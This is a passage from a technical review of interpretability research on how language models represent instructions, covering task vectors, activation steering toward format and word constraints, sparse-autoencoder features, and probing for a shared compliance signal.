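Bigoulaeva and colleagues describe instruction vectors as "eager", meaning that the model summarizes the instruction before it reads the query. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, published a year earlier by Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), seems to find the opposite. They gave Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion parameters a series of questions and answers, each in the format "Q: true A: false". At every formatting token, they tested whether a linear probe could recognize the task and whether inserting that token's activation into a prompt without examples made the model perform it.

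After the first complete example, the probe could recognize the task at almost any formatting token. This remained true for groups of tasks with a shared vocabulary, so the probe was not relying only on topic. But for most tasks, only the activation at the colon just before the answer transferred the task to a new prompt. Activations from "Q", "A" and the line break had almost no effect. The main results also held in Qwen3 models of 4 to 14 billion parameters.

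Additional examples improved the transferable vector on 12 of 14 simple tasks. The exceptions were counting the colours or fruits in a list of three words. The models became much better at counting with more examples, but a vector taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of their accuracy. Counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, and Li and colleagues suggest that a single activation may not capture or restart that process.

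The two studies used different prompts, so their results do not directly contradict each other. By the end of a written instruction, the model has the information it needs to summarize the task. With a series of examples, each new pair may change what the task appears to be, so it would make sense for the model to form its summary only when it has to answer. Li and colleagues did not test written instructions, so their results are not evidence against a summary forming early in that case.

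The "Q" before the final query comes after all the examples, though, when the model has as much information about the task as it would have at the end of an instruction. If models generally prepared for a task as soon as they could, this token should have carried a transferable vector. It usually did not, and one reason may be that Li and colleagues used a stricter test. They patched one layer at a time and required the exact answer, while Bigoulaeva and colleagues patched up to three layers and counted any improvement in the answer's rank. If early task information works through several layers together, single-layer patches would tend to miss it.

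Other results from Li and colleagues suggest that information present before the query can affect the answer. When they moved activations from the colon after "Q" to the colon before the answer, the task partly transferred. A model could store the task early and convert it into an effective form just before answering. Running both patching methods on the same tasks, once with instructions and once with examples, would show whether this holds for both kinds of prompt.

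Timing also matters during the response. Giving antonyms for three words in a row required the vector to remain effective after the first answer. It did on some repetitive tasks, but its effect often faded as the response continued. When each word required a different operation, the vector supported only the first, and representations of the later operations formed at the commas between answers. Many IFEval constraints, such as a ban on a word, apply until the end of the response, so a representation that is strong at the last token of the prompt may have weakened by the third paragraph. Li and colleagues conclude that steering methods should not rely on a stable task state and may have to restore the representation at critical points.

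## Adding vectors to make a model follow an instruction

If a model's representation of a task fades during the response, adding it back at every token may help. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) do this with vectors for constraints such as lower case, a length limit or a required word. They tested the tuned versions of four open-weight models: Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion parameters), Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Mistral 7B. The vectors often work, but one that makes a model write in lower case may just supply that request, without making the model more likely to obey other instructions. Only a vector that made the model more obedient in general would support the strong form of the single-mechanism hypothesis.

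### Computing a vector for a constraint

Take the prompts "Write a resume" and "Write a resume in lower case". The constraint makes their activations differ, but the difference within a single pair also depends on the topic. Stolfo and colleagues therefore average over many base requests:

1. For each of *N* base requests, they run the model with and without the constraint. They save the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, *xᵢ⁺* with the constraint and *xᵢ* without it, at one layer.
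2. They average the differences, *v = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ)*, and divide the result by its length, which gives a direction of length one, *u = v/‖v‖*.
3. They measure how far activations usually extend along this direction when the prompt contains the constraint, *z̄ = (1/N) Σᵢ xᵢ⁺·u*.
4. On a new prompt, they replace the residual stream *x′* at that layer with *x′ + cu*, where *c = z̄ − x′·u*. They do this at every token position.

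Because *u* has length one, the steered activation's component along *u* is always exactly *z̄*. If *z̄* is 30 and the current component is 12, *c* is 18. At a token where the component is 33, *c* is −3. The researchers used this formula to set the strength for format constraints. For length, they tried several values of *c* by hand, and for individual words they searched near the value the formula gives.

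To choose a layer for each format constraint, they tried a range of layers on eight validation prompts. They rejected any layer that produced text extremely predictable to GPT-2, a small older model, because such text is often repetitive. They kept the most accurate of the remaining layers, or did not steer if none beat the unsteered model. When the prompt to Phi-3 left out the constraint, they chose layer 10 for avoiding commas, layer 18 for lower case and layer 28 for capitals. These differences are weak evidence that the model stores the constraints in different places, because with eight prompts a single response changes the accuracy by 12.5 percentage points.

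### Format constraints

Stolfo and colleagues tested format constraints on 163 IFEval prompts covering 12 kinds of formatting and a range of languages. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reports the numerical accuracies, averaged over constraint types.

| Model | No constraint in prompt | Vector only | Written constraint only | Written constraint + vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9% | 30.1% | 72.5% | 78.6% |
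| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6% | 30.1% | 66.8% | 76.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 14.1% | 61.8% | 63.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4% | 28.9% | 85.7% | 86.6% |

The first column is above zero because a response can satisfy a constraint by accident, for example by containing no commas. The vector alone adds 7 to 20 percentage points, far less than writing the constraint in the prompt does. When the prompt already contains the constraint, the vector helps noticeably in two of the four models. These figures can shift by several points. When Heyman and Vandeputte reran the original code, the vector alone reached 39.1% in Gemma 2 2B and 19.8% in Mistral.

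Results also varied widely between constraints, which the averages don't show. For upper and lower case, Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B did better with only the vector than with only the written instruction. The vector for ending with an exact phrase had little effect, since every prompt requires a different phrase and averaging over prompts removes whatever identifies it. Adding a vector did not help any model answer with one of three fixed phrases, such as "My answer is yes.", at any layer. The vector for putting a title in double angle brackets sometimes made the model write "<<<" over and over.

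Heyman and Vandeputte obtained much better results by training both the direction and its strength. To see what a written instruction does inside a model, they compared the activations for the same response with and without the instruction in the prompt. In an example with Llama 3.2 3B and an instruction to flatter the user, the difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. They therefore let the strength depend on the current activation,

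*x̃ = x + α · max(0, x·w + b) · z*,

where training sets the direction *z*, the weights *w* and the constant *b* separately for each constraint. On the IFEval format prompts, without the constraint in the prompt, this method reached 55–66% at a single layer. A trained vector with the same strength at every token reached only 11–19%. Adapting the strength therefore matters a great deal, which fits the finding of Li and colleagues that task representations form and fade at particular points in a response.

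Even this method could not reproduce the effect of every written constraint. Five of the 12 format types need an argument, such as the number of sections, which one vector per type cannot supply. For several types, training barely reduced the difference between the steered activations and those from the written instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte infer that a single direction cannot capture the effect of these instructions.

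### Length limits and individual words

To control length, Stolfo and colleagues computed a single "conciseness" vector from 50 base requests with added instructions such as "Be concise". Phi-3's answers became shorter as they increased the vector's strength. When asked for a movie plot, the model wrote 15 sentences without steering, 3 at strength 20 and 1 at strength 40. The researchers then tested 200 base requests with a limit of one to five sentences. Adding the vector at strength 20 significantly increased compliance with all five limits.

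The researchers computed the vector from vague requests for brevity, and it also helped with exact limits, so it transferred to new wordings. But they added it at the same strength whether the limit was one sentence or five. It can help with every limit just by shortening every answer, and would presumably reduce compliance if the prompt asked for at least ten sentences. They also computed vectors from requests for an exact number of sentences, and these vectors significantly improved compliance for four of the five numbers.

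Instructions to include or exclude a word require a separate vector for each keyword, and Stolfo and colleagues computed each one from only 20 base requests. They tested these vectors on Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B, with 86 prompts for including a word and 117 for excluding one. Adding the vector for "include this word" made the word appear more often, whether or not the prompt contained the instruction.

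Making a model avoid a word was harder. The researchers first computed vectors from prompts such as "ensure the word does not appear". When they converted these vectors into scores for words in the vocabulary, the forbidden word itself often scored highest, as happened with "fish" and "books". They therefore tried subtracting the vector for including the word instead. This worked better and reduced forbidden words whether or not the prompt also banned them. In one example, Phi-3 was told to explain a procedure without the word "step" but wrote "By following these steps". With steering, it called the procedure a "comprehensive guide".

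Yang and colleagues' work on lexical task heads left open how models represent prohibitions. In these vectors, the forbidden word is often prominent, and the prohibition is too weak to cancel it. The model must represent the prohibition somewhere, because written bans make it use the word less often. That representation may depend on the context and disappear when the researchers average over prompts.

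### Several constraints at once, and base models

Stolfo and colleagues also steered Phi-3 towards two constraints at once, adding each vector at its own layer. Earlier work had found that merging several vectors into one mostly failed. Stolfo and colleagues tested two pairs of constraints. One pair combined format with length, and the other combined lower case with a forbidden word. Adding separate vectors improved compliance with both constraints in each pair. They did not test conflicting constraints, which they expect to cause problems.

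Vectors from the tuned Gemma 2 models also worked in the corresponding base models. In the 2B model, they raised compliance with format constraints more than the base model's own vectors did, whether or not the prompt contained the constraint. A conciseness vector from the tuned 9B model shortened the answers of the 9B base model. A base model can therefore use a representation that its tuned version forms more effectively, as Davidson and colleagues also found with instruction-derived function vectors. Stolfo and colleagues did not try transferring vectors between model families or sizes.

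### The cost in quality

Steering a model to write entirely in lower case is useless if it no longer answers the request. To measure how much steering reduces response quality, Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o write up to five yes-or-no questions about each base request, such as whether an essay follows a logical structure. GPT-4o then answered the questions for each response, and the quality score is the share answered "yes".

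For format constraints, steering lowered quality slightly when the prompt contained the constraint, except in Gemma 2 2B. When the prompt omitted the constraint, steering lowered quality somewhat more, about as much as writing the constraint in the prompt did. Some individual answers became much worse. When steered towards capital letters, Phi-3 repeated a sentence about a film character's redemption, and its quality score fell from 1 to 0.4. In another answer, it wrongly listed Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi among the original 13 colonies. For word constraints, the average loss was at most about 0.03, although stronger steering against a word lowered quality further.

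Vectors compare less favourably with written constraints once compliance is taken into account. In the rerun by Heyman and Vandeputte, adding vectors to Phi-3 raised accuracy by 17 percentage points and lowered coherence by 5.9 points on a 100-point scale. Writing the constraint in the prompt raised accuracy by 61 percentage points and lowered coherence by 7.8 points.

### SAIF and sparse autoencoders

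The vectors of Stolfo and colleagues each combine many components, and it is hard to tell which of them matter. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, split such vectors into smaller parts with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that translates an activation *z* into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then reconstructs the activation from the list:

*a = σ(zW₁ + b₁)*,  *ẑ = aW₂ + b₂*.

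Here σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each entry of *a* is a feature, and the matching row of *W₂* is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For example, one feature in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B activates on "translated", names of languages, and the words "from" and "to".

He and colleagues used existing autoencoders for the tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with about 65,000, 131,000 and 32,000 features respectively. They studied five instructions: including a keyword, summarizing, and translating into French, English or Chinese. For each instruction, they made 800 pairs of prompts, one with the instruction and one without. They worded every instruction in six ways, three in English and one each in Chinese, German and Japanese, because vectors from a single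 wording barely worked when they rephrased the instruction.

They scored each feature by how often the instruction switches it on:

*Cⱼ = share of pairs in which feature j is zero without the instruction and above zero with it*.

A feature that the instruction switches on in 600 of the 800 pairs scores 0.75. The researchers kept the highest-scoring features and added their directions to the residual stream, scaling each by the feature's average strength in prompts with the instruction.

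No single feature was enough to make the model follow an instruction. The top feature for French translation never produced a correct translation when added alone, and neither did the feature that responds to "translated". Success stayed near zero with fewer than five features, improved at around ten, peaked at 15 and declined as the number rose to 30. He and colleagues conclude that an instruction consists of several concepts. They acknowledge that sparse autoencoders also tend to split one concept into many features. The peak at 15 may therefore reflect the autoencoder as much as the model.

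He et al. used GPT-4o-mini to grade responses on two measures. Strict accuracy counts only responses that carry out the instruction, while loose accuracy also counts those that mention it without carrying it out. They report strict accuracy above 30% across the tasks, but a more detailed result for French translation in Gemma 2 2B is 23%. On that task, steering reached 64% loose accuracy, compared with 75% for the written instruction.

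The loose successes show that a model can represent a task without performing it, because steering put the topic of the instruction into the responses without making the model do what the instruction asks. One steered response begins "French Translation:" and then asks the user to rewrite the text in French. Another, meant to include the keyword "Sunday", says that including Sunday requires more information. Some failures also show the topic alone, repeating the word "Translation".

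SAIF worked best at the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, which suggests a similar explanation. Loose accuracy was 64% there and 33% one layer earlier, and steering at still earlier layers produced repetitive, irrelevant text. Function vectors, by contrast, seem to rely on later layers and have little effect when added late. At the last layer, SAIF's features can affect the next token only by making some words more likely. A few French words at the start of an answer may then be enough for the model to continue in French, since it reads its own output.

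### What a constraint vector supplies

The two studies compare prompts with and without an instruction. Neither selects activations by whether the model obeyed. Their vectors will therefore contain whatever the instruction adds, including the identity of the task. A vector for compliance needs a different comparison, with the same constraint on both sides:

- request vector = average activation with the constraint − average activation without it
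- compliance vector = average activation when the model follows the constraint − average activation when it does not

The vectors work even when the prompt states no constraint, which shows that they carry the content of the request. If the prompt is only "Write a resume", a general tendency to obey would not make the model write in lower case. The vocabulary scores support this. The JSON vector favours an opening brace and "json", the lower-case vector favours "lower", and the Urdu vector favours "Pakistan". Stolfo and colleagues also plotted the differences between paired prompts in two dimensions. Several constraints, such as JSON format and avoiding commas, formed separate clusters, while the two constraints on capital letters lay close together.

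A vector may also encode the model's preparation to carry out the request. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) varied only the activations used to build the vector, in three tuned models and four families of steering tasks. The strongest vectors came from points where the model was about to produce the behaviour, whether or not the behaviour had already appeared in the text. Stolfo and colleagues use such a point, the last token before the response. Their lower-case vector may therefore partly encode "start writing in lower case" as well as "the user wants lower case", both of which would be specific to lower case.

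Suppose researchers add a vector built from lower-case prompts to four other kinds of prompt. The results should depend on what it contains.

| Prompt | If the vector supplies "write in lower case" | If the vector raises compliance in general |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | More lower case | Little change |
| Asks for lower case | More lower case | More lower case |
| Asks for capitals | Fewer capitals | More capitals |
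| Bans a word | Little change | The ban works more often |

Improvement on the constraint that the vector came from (second row) cannot distinguish the two explanations. The third row is the most informative because the explanations predict opposite results there. The experiment with forbidden words is close to that case. If the vector for including "step" strongly pushed the model to obey instructions in general, subtracting it should have made the model worse at obeying the written ban. Instead, the model obeyed the ban better. The vector may still have a small compliance component, but its keyword content clearly has a larger effect.

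### Trying a vector on other instructions

A direct test of the strong form would compute a compliance vector from some constraint types, such as JSON format, lower case and length limits, and add it to prompts that state a different type, such as a ban on the word "experience". The researchers would have to choose the layer and strength using only the original types, and compare the result with random vectors and with the request vectors. Heo and colleagues steered with a direction that separates success from failure, but they tested it on the same five constraint types they had used to derive it.

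Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, ran a related test with a vector from instructions about values. They studied ten values, such as security and tradition, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each value, they computed two vectors that separate responses expressing it from responses that do not. One came from responses to a system prompt telling the model to prioritize the value, and the other from responses without such a prompt. Subtracting the second from the first leaves what the instruction adds.

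These differences were similar across the ten values, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476, and their mean direction accounted for 48–68% of the variance. Han and colleagues suggest that this direction encodes a general mechanism for complying with system prompts. However, the system prompts for all ten values use the same five templates, so the direction may partly reflect the mere presence of such a prompt.

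The mean direction did affect some unrelated instructions. It increased compliance with system prompts that encouraged the model to answer harmful requests, and it improved translation into a specified grammatical gender. The first result could come from weakening refusal, as Han and colleagues suggest, but that would not explain the second.

Han and colleagues report that adding the direction produced negligible gains on structural constraints such as strict JSON formatting. They explain this by saying that steering cannot give a model abilities it lacks, but a direction unrelated to formatting would also produce no gain. Researchers could test which explanation is right by steering on constraints that a model follows only some of the time, since the model is at least partly able to follow those.

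The result is therefore weak evidence that no direction raises compliance with every instruction. Han and colleagues also tested only one direction. They built it by comparing prompted with unprompted responses, so it too may mostly represent a kind of request. A direction that separates obedience from disobedience across many constraints could behave differently.

An average effect can also hide opposite effects on individual prompts. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, which found that a steering vector can work on some inputs and have a weak or reversed effect on others. A test on new constraint types should therefore report, for each type, how many failures the vector fixes and how many successes it turns into failures.

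Some methods try to improve compliance in general without looking for a compliance direction. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) changes the stored information that attention heads read from the prompt, and adjusts the strength of the change at each step to keep the output plausible. The prompt specifies what the model should do, so the same procedure can be used for many constraints. Success with such a method would show that models often fail because an instruction has too little influence on the response. Even then, compliance might not depend on a single mechanism, since a stronger ban on the word "experience" and a stronger request for JSON could act through different components.

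## Testing whether different constraints share one compliance signal

A direct way to check whether different constraints share a signal is to train a probe on one constraint and test it on another. Rocchetti and Ferrara did this with nine tasks in the tuned versions of three open-weight models: Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They conclude that models follow instructions by coordinating separate language skills, not through one universal mechanism. Their results are evidence against a single signal that serves every task equally well, but they are also consistent with a partly shared signal, especially in Llama. In addition, their probes detect whether a finished text matches a request rather than predict whether the model will comply.

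### Matching prompts with ready-made responses

Each task has a set of options, and every prompt asks for one of them.

| Task | Options | Source of the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Character count | 30, 50, 100, 140, 200 or 280 | Language models and web text |
| Word count | Any number from 2 to 21 | Language models and web text |
| Include a word | 16 words, such as "dog" and "the" | Language models and web text |
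| Avoid a word | The same 16 words | Language models and web text |
| JSON | Ten subjects, such as an animal or a sport | Language models |
| Topic | World, sports, business or technology | News articles |
| Sentiment | Positive or negative | Film and product reviews |
| Register | Formal or informal | A text-editing dataset |
| Toxicity | Toxic or non-toxic | Online comments |

Rocchetti and Ferrara wrote five prompt templates per task and collected a fixed set of responses from four language models and several text collections. To create failures, they paired a prompt with a response that was correct for a different option. For example, a good 20-word sentence counts as a success after a request for 20 words and as a failure after a request for five. They then ran each of the three models once over the prompt and response together and saved the activations, so the models read the responses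 rather than writing them in answer to the prompts.

Swapping has two advantages. It makes the failures as fluent as the successes, so a probe can't find them by detecting broken text. It also makes it hard for a linear probe to succeed unless the model has compared the response with the request. Take the sentiment task. Let *r* be 1 if the prompt asks for a positive review and −1 if it asks for a negative one, and let *a* be 1 or −1 for the sentiment of the review itself. The two match when *r* and *a* are equal. If the activations contained only *r* and *a*, a linear probe would compute

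*score = w₁r + w₂a + b*.

The probe's average score is *b* for the two matching cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and also for the two mismatched cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so it can't score matches higher than mismatches on average. If a linear probe does score matches higher on balanced data, the activations must contain information about the combination of request and response.

The swap suits some tasks better than others. A sentence written to avoid "cat" will usually avoid "dog" as well, so it is rarely a real failure for a prompt that bans "dog". In the JSON task, the options are subjects, so a JSON object describing a vehicle is the wrong response to a prompt about an animal but is still valid JSON. If the researchers created this task's failures as they describe, its probe detects whether the subject is right, not whether the format is valid.

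### One general probe against nine specialists

Rocchetti and Ferrara trained a specialist probe on each task and a general probe on all nine together. The specialists scored between 0.60 and 0.84, where guessing gives 0.5. The general probe scored 0.68 in Gemma, 0.72 in Llama and 0.63 in Qwen, consistently worse than the specialists. The researchers take this as evidence that the tasks share little.

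A general probe could score above chance even if the tasks shared nothing, because it could add up nine unrelated directions. For a rough estimate of its accuracy, suppose each task has its own direction, along which matches and mismatches differ by two standard deviations. A specialist probe with its threshold halfway between them is right with probability Φ(1) = 0.84, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A general probe that adds all nine directions has the same signal on any one task but noise from all nine. If the noise is independent, its standard deviation is √9 = 3 times as large, so the general probe is right with probability Φ(1/3) = 0.63.

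Qwen's score matches the calculated one. Llama's 0.72 and Gemma's 0.68 are higher than the calculation allows, even though it assumes every specialist has the best score in the study. The tasks in these two models therefore probably share some information. The alternative is that the noise in the nine directions is not independent, which can't be ruled out from the scores alone.

### Partial transfer, strongest in Llama

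Testing a specialist probe on the other tasks is a stricter check for sharing, because the probe cannot learn the new task's direction. Rocchetti and Ferrara found that transfer was weak and occurred mostly between tasks requiring similar skills. Transfer was strongest in Llama.

They also checked how much a probe can learn from the response text alone. Qwen's probes relied heavily on general features of the text, while signals in Llama were more specific to the constraint. Transfer was nevertheless weaker in Qwen than in Llama. This suggests that the probes didn't transfer by detecting something like length or fluency, because transfer would then have been strongest in Qwen.

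With only three models, the cause is hard to identify. Llama is 16 times the size of Qwen and probably better at the tasks. Bigoulaeva and colleagues warn that a model that can't do a task may have no representation of the instruction, or one with different properties, so they measured whether each model's answers were at least of the right type, even when wrong. The same check would help here, since a model with half a billion parameters may be unable to tell whether a sentence fits a 140-character limit.

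The partial transfer is compatible with the failure that Heo and colleagues found on new constraint types. They tried to predict compliance before the response, while Rocchetti and Ferrara detected a mismatch in existing text. A model could have a partly shared signal that existing text does not fit the request, without any shared signal that its upcoming response will fail to comply.

But a shared mismatch signal need not come from a mechanism for checking constraints. Language models continuously predict the next token, and a response to the wrong option is less predictable. After a request for an animal, a description of a truck is unexpected. So is the sixth word of an answer that should have had five. A probe that detected surprise would transfer between tasks, and it would do so best in a model that is good at predicting compliant text. Researchers could measure this without a probe,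 by calculating how much the prompt raises the probability of each token in a response of *T* tokens:

*S = (1/T) Σₜ [log P(rₜ | prompt, earlier tokens) − log P(rₜ | earlier tokens)]*.

If *S* separated matches from mismatches as well as the transferred probes did, those probes would not be evidence of a separate compliance signal. The model might use nine different mechanisms to predict the text, and all nine would produce high surprisal when the text was wrong.

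Low transfer also needs a baseline. Jayabahu compares the transferred probe's score on the second task with its score on its original task and with the score of a new probe trained on the second task. If the new probe also fails, the layer contains no detectable signal for the second task, so a transfer score near chance can't be used to judge whether the two tasks share a signal. If the new probe succeeds where the transferred one fails, the layer does contain a signal for the second task, but in a different direction.

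### Removing one task's information from another

The ablation experiment asks whether the probe for one task depends on information that another task also uses. Rocchetti and Ferrara used iterative nullspace projection, which fits one probe after another and removes each probe's direction, to find a set of directions for a source task. They then removed those directions from the activations of a target task and scored the target's original probe again. They express the result as a share of the probe's margin over chance:

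*normalized drop = (score before − score after) / (score before − 0.5)*.

If the score falls from 0.90 to 0.70, the normalized drop is 0.20/0.40 = 0.5, so the probe has lost half its advantage over guessing. A weak probe that falls from 0.60 to 0.55 has the same normalized drop. Small random changes in the weakest specialists' scores can therefore look like substantial dependencies.

Only a few pairs of tasks showed a clear dependency, and it was often one-way, so that removing task A's directions harmed task B's probe but not vice versa. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that tasks draw on each other's skills selectively. They call the ablation causal, but they measured probe scores, not what the model writes. They describe this experiment as primarily diagnostic in the study's limitations.

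They also scored the target's original probe without fitting a new one. Jiang explains in *Refit the Probe* why this matters. The study tested small models on three problems with known answers: whether a string has an odd or even number of ones (parity), how deeply brackets are nested, and the result of combining a series of rearrangements of three objects. After removing a single probe direction, Jiang fitted a new probe to the same activations. In 58 of 60 runs, its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. For bracket depth in a four-layer transformer, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before the removal and after refitting, although removing the direction reduced the model's performance by about a third.

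The drop in performance therefore does not show that the model needed information about bracket depth. On the other two problems, removing one direction reduced performance by at most 4.9%, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the model did not use the information. Performance fell much more when Jiang removed many directions.

| Problem and model | Directions removed | Accuracy of a new probe (chance) | Loss from removing probe directions | Loss from removing random directions |
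|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth, transformer | 100 | 0.31 (0.09) | 93% | 59% |
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 0.66 (0.50) | 95% | 0.1% |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.51 (0.50) | 46% | 0% |
| Three-object rearrangements, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.18 (0.17) | 98% | 2% |

Mamba and Mamba-2 process text with a running state instead of attention. The losses are relative to the model's margin over chance, and all figures are averages over four training runs. In the first two rows, the new probes still beat chance, so some of the information remains. In the first row, removing any 100 of the model's 128 dimensions does a lot of harm. The contrast is much clearer when only 32 directions are removed, with a loss of 83% for the probe directions and 4% for random ones.

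Even removing all the information a linear probe can detect doesn't always harm the model's performance. In one run of Mamba on parity, removing 23 directions left a new probe at 51.4% accuracy, about chance, but the model still solved the problem. The information may have survived in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

Rocchetti and Ferrara avoid the worst of these problems because they remove many directions. But without a new probe for the target task, neither a large nor a small drop in the original probe's score is conclusive. Suppose the activations for the word-inclusion task contain both a general signal that the response fits the request and a specific record that the required word has appeared. The inclusion probe may use only the record, because it is more reliable. If removing the toxicity task's directions then deletes the general signal, the probe will score as well as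 before, and the experiment will show no dependency even though the two tasks share a signal. If the probe relies on the general signal instead, its score will collapse even though the record is intact.

The asymmetry between tasks could also come from the number of directions removed rather than from skills. If nullspace projection finds 80 directions for one task and ten for another, removing the 80 is more likely to disturb any given probe. Removing the same number of random directions would show how much of each drop comes from the number alone.

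A test of the single-mechanism hypothesis would remove the directions while the model writes and measure how often it obeys other constraints. The choice of layer would matter. In the 12-layer Pythia-160M, Jiang found that the probe for bracket depth was most accurate at the last layer, but removing its direction did the most damage four layers earlier. Changing one layer at a time might also miss effects that depend on several layers together, as with the patches of Bigoulaeva and colleagues, whose combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects.

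### How similar are the subspaces?

Nullspace projection gives each task a set of directions that span a subspace. Rocchetti and Ferrara compared these subspaces to see whether different tasks use the same part of the activations. They pooled test activations from all nine tasks and projected them onto each task's subspace. They then measured how strongly the projections correlate, giving more weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot. A similarity of 1 means two subspaces capture the same information, and 0 means they capture unrelated information.

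No two tasks were very similar, and the groupings differed between models:

- In Gemma, including and avoiding words formed a group with topic and toxicity. The two counting tasks and JSON were in another, together with register and sentiment.
- In Llama, character count stood alone. Word count was grouped with toxicity, avoiding words and sentiment, while JSON was grouped with register, including words and topic.
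- In Qwen, avoiding words was paired with toxicity, register with topic, and including words with sentiment. The structural tasks formed their own group.

Rocchetti and Ferrara see recurring families of skills here, such as filtering out unwanted content and controlling the structure of a response. Toxicity and avoiding words are grouped together in all three models, but the three structural tasks are all in different groups in Llama. Counting characters and counting words should draw on similar skills if any two tasks do, so their separation is hard to explain by shared skills. The clustering method would also produce groups from random distances, and with nine tasks and three models, we would expect a few pairs to recur by chance.

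Low similarity is weak evidence of separate mechanisms. The researchers took each task's activations from the layer and part of the sequence where its probe worked best, so two subspaces may differ because they come from different layers, as the researchers acknowledge. Prompt wording also matters, as Noël showed for directions that represent a single concept. A useful baseline would split one task's data by prompt template, find a subspace for each half, and compare the two. If they were no more similar than the subspaces for JSON and sentiment, the method could not distinguish shared from separate information.

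### Why the probes fail before the response begins

Rocchetti and Ferrara also tracked probe scores through the text. The scores stayed at chance throughout the prompt, rose sharply when the response began, remained stable through its body and peaked at the token that ends it. The researchers conclude that models monitor constraints during generation instead of planning for them.

The design guarantees the chance-level scores, so they do not support this conclusion. Activations at the end of the prompt can't depend on text that comes later. Each prompt was paired with equal numbers of matching and mismatched responses, so its activations were the same in both cases and no probe could score above 0.5.

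Suppose Llama reads a request for a five-word sentence and its activations already contain a complete plan for one. The researchers then supply a 20-word sentence by another writer. A probe on the prompt would have to predict which sentence the researchers were about to supply, and the model's plan has no bearing on their choice. The probe would score 0.5 whether or not the model had planned anything. The score is still a useful check on the data, since a higher one would have meant that the labels could be predicted from the prompts.

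To test whether a prompt's activations predict the model's behavior, researchers have to let the model answer and label the activations by what it wrote. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) does this to train probes that predict a property of the output, and when a probe is confident enough, the system stops the computation early and acts on the prediction. Heo and colleagues labelled their data in the same way. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* trains a probe at every layer and at each position between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. Rocchetti and Ferrara could not learn anything about these positions by swapping responses, because the positions come before the response.

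| | Predicting compliance | Recognizing it in text |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the response | The model under study | Anyone |
| Label | Whether the model's own response complies | Whether the supplied response fits the prompt |
| Position of the probe | Before the response | During or after the response |
| What a high score could mean | The model's state, or the difficulty of the prompt, goes with later success | The model has compared the text with the request |

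The rise during the response is evidence about recognition, but "monitoring" is a strong word for it. A model can represent a mismatch without using it to choose the next word, and these models did not choose any words. The peak at the end could reflect a final check, as Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest. It could also arise because the last position follows the whole text, and some constraints, such as a length of exactly 20 words, can't be judged until the response ends.

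### Early layers and surface cues

Probes for structural constraints became accurate in early layers, while probes for semantic constraints, such as topic, became accurate in later layers. Rocchetti and Ferrara interpret this as a hierarchy of complexity. The accuracy in early layers could also come from cues that require little understanding of the constraint.

Repetition is the most obvious cue that could be mistaken for a compliance signal. If the prompt requires the word "dog" and the response contains it, an attention head that detects repeated tokens can register the match without representing whether the word is required or banned. The same head would respond when the prompt bans "dog" and the response uses it anyway, so its output would correlate with success on the first task and failure on the second. Swapping responses between options does not remove this cue, because the repetition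 depends on both the prompt and the response.

Jayabahu found a similar dependence on wording when testing whether probes for the presence of an instruction transfer to new phrasings. Probes at layers 24 and 32 transferred, but those at earlier layers were specific to the original wording. Jayabahu suggests that the earlier-layer probes had learned to detect the cue itself.

A classifier given only the text can show how much such cues contribute, and in recent studies its accuracy is often close to the probe's. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme example in which a probe could tell with 98.2% accuracy whether a question concerned events after the model's training cutoff, but classifiers using simple features of the question's text reached 94.0–95.2%, mostly because the questions mentioned a year. When predicting whether the model would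 answer correctly, the probe beat the best text baseline by at most 3 percentage points, which is within the noise.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports a small but more reliable advantage for its probe. In a model with 4 billion parameters, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.778 for a classifier trained on features of the text. The text classifier therefore achieved almost nine tenths of the probe's improvement over guessing. The results for an 8-billion-parameter model were nearly the same. Adding the probe's score to the text classifier raised its AUROC by about 0.04 in both models, so the activations contained information that the text features missed.

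The right baseline for the nine tasks would use both the prompt and the response. Its features could include the number of words they share and the difference between the requested and actual length. The check on the response alone can't replace this baseline, because it misses every cue that depends on both. If the baseline matched the early-layer probes but not the later ones, the early probes' accuracy would probably come from surface cues.

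### Tests that look for shared components

A universal mechanism for recognizing violations might appear as individual features that respond to every kind of violation. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) used sparse autoencoders to search for features that respond more to ungrammatical sentences than to well-formed ones. A feature had to meet all three of their criteria to count as a violation detector. No features were consistently shared across all categories of grammatical violation, and the three criteria were not jointly met across the phenomena studied. Some phenomena did show partial evidence of features with a selective causal role.

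Unlike instructions, grammar rules don't have to be stated in a prompt, so this is only an analogy. It does show that the lack of a universal detector isn't limited to Rocchetti and Ferrara's nine tasks or their swapped responses. A shared detector would also be harder to find because the autoencoders tend to split one concept into several features.

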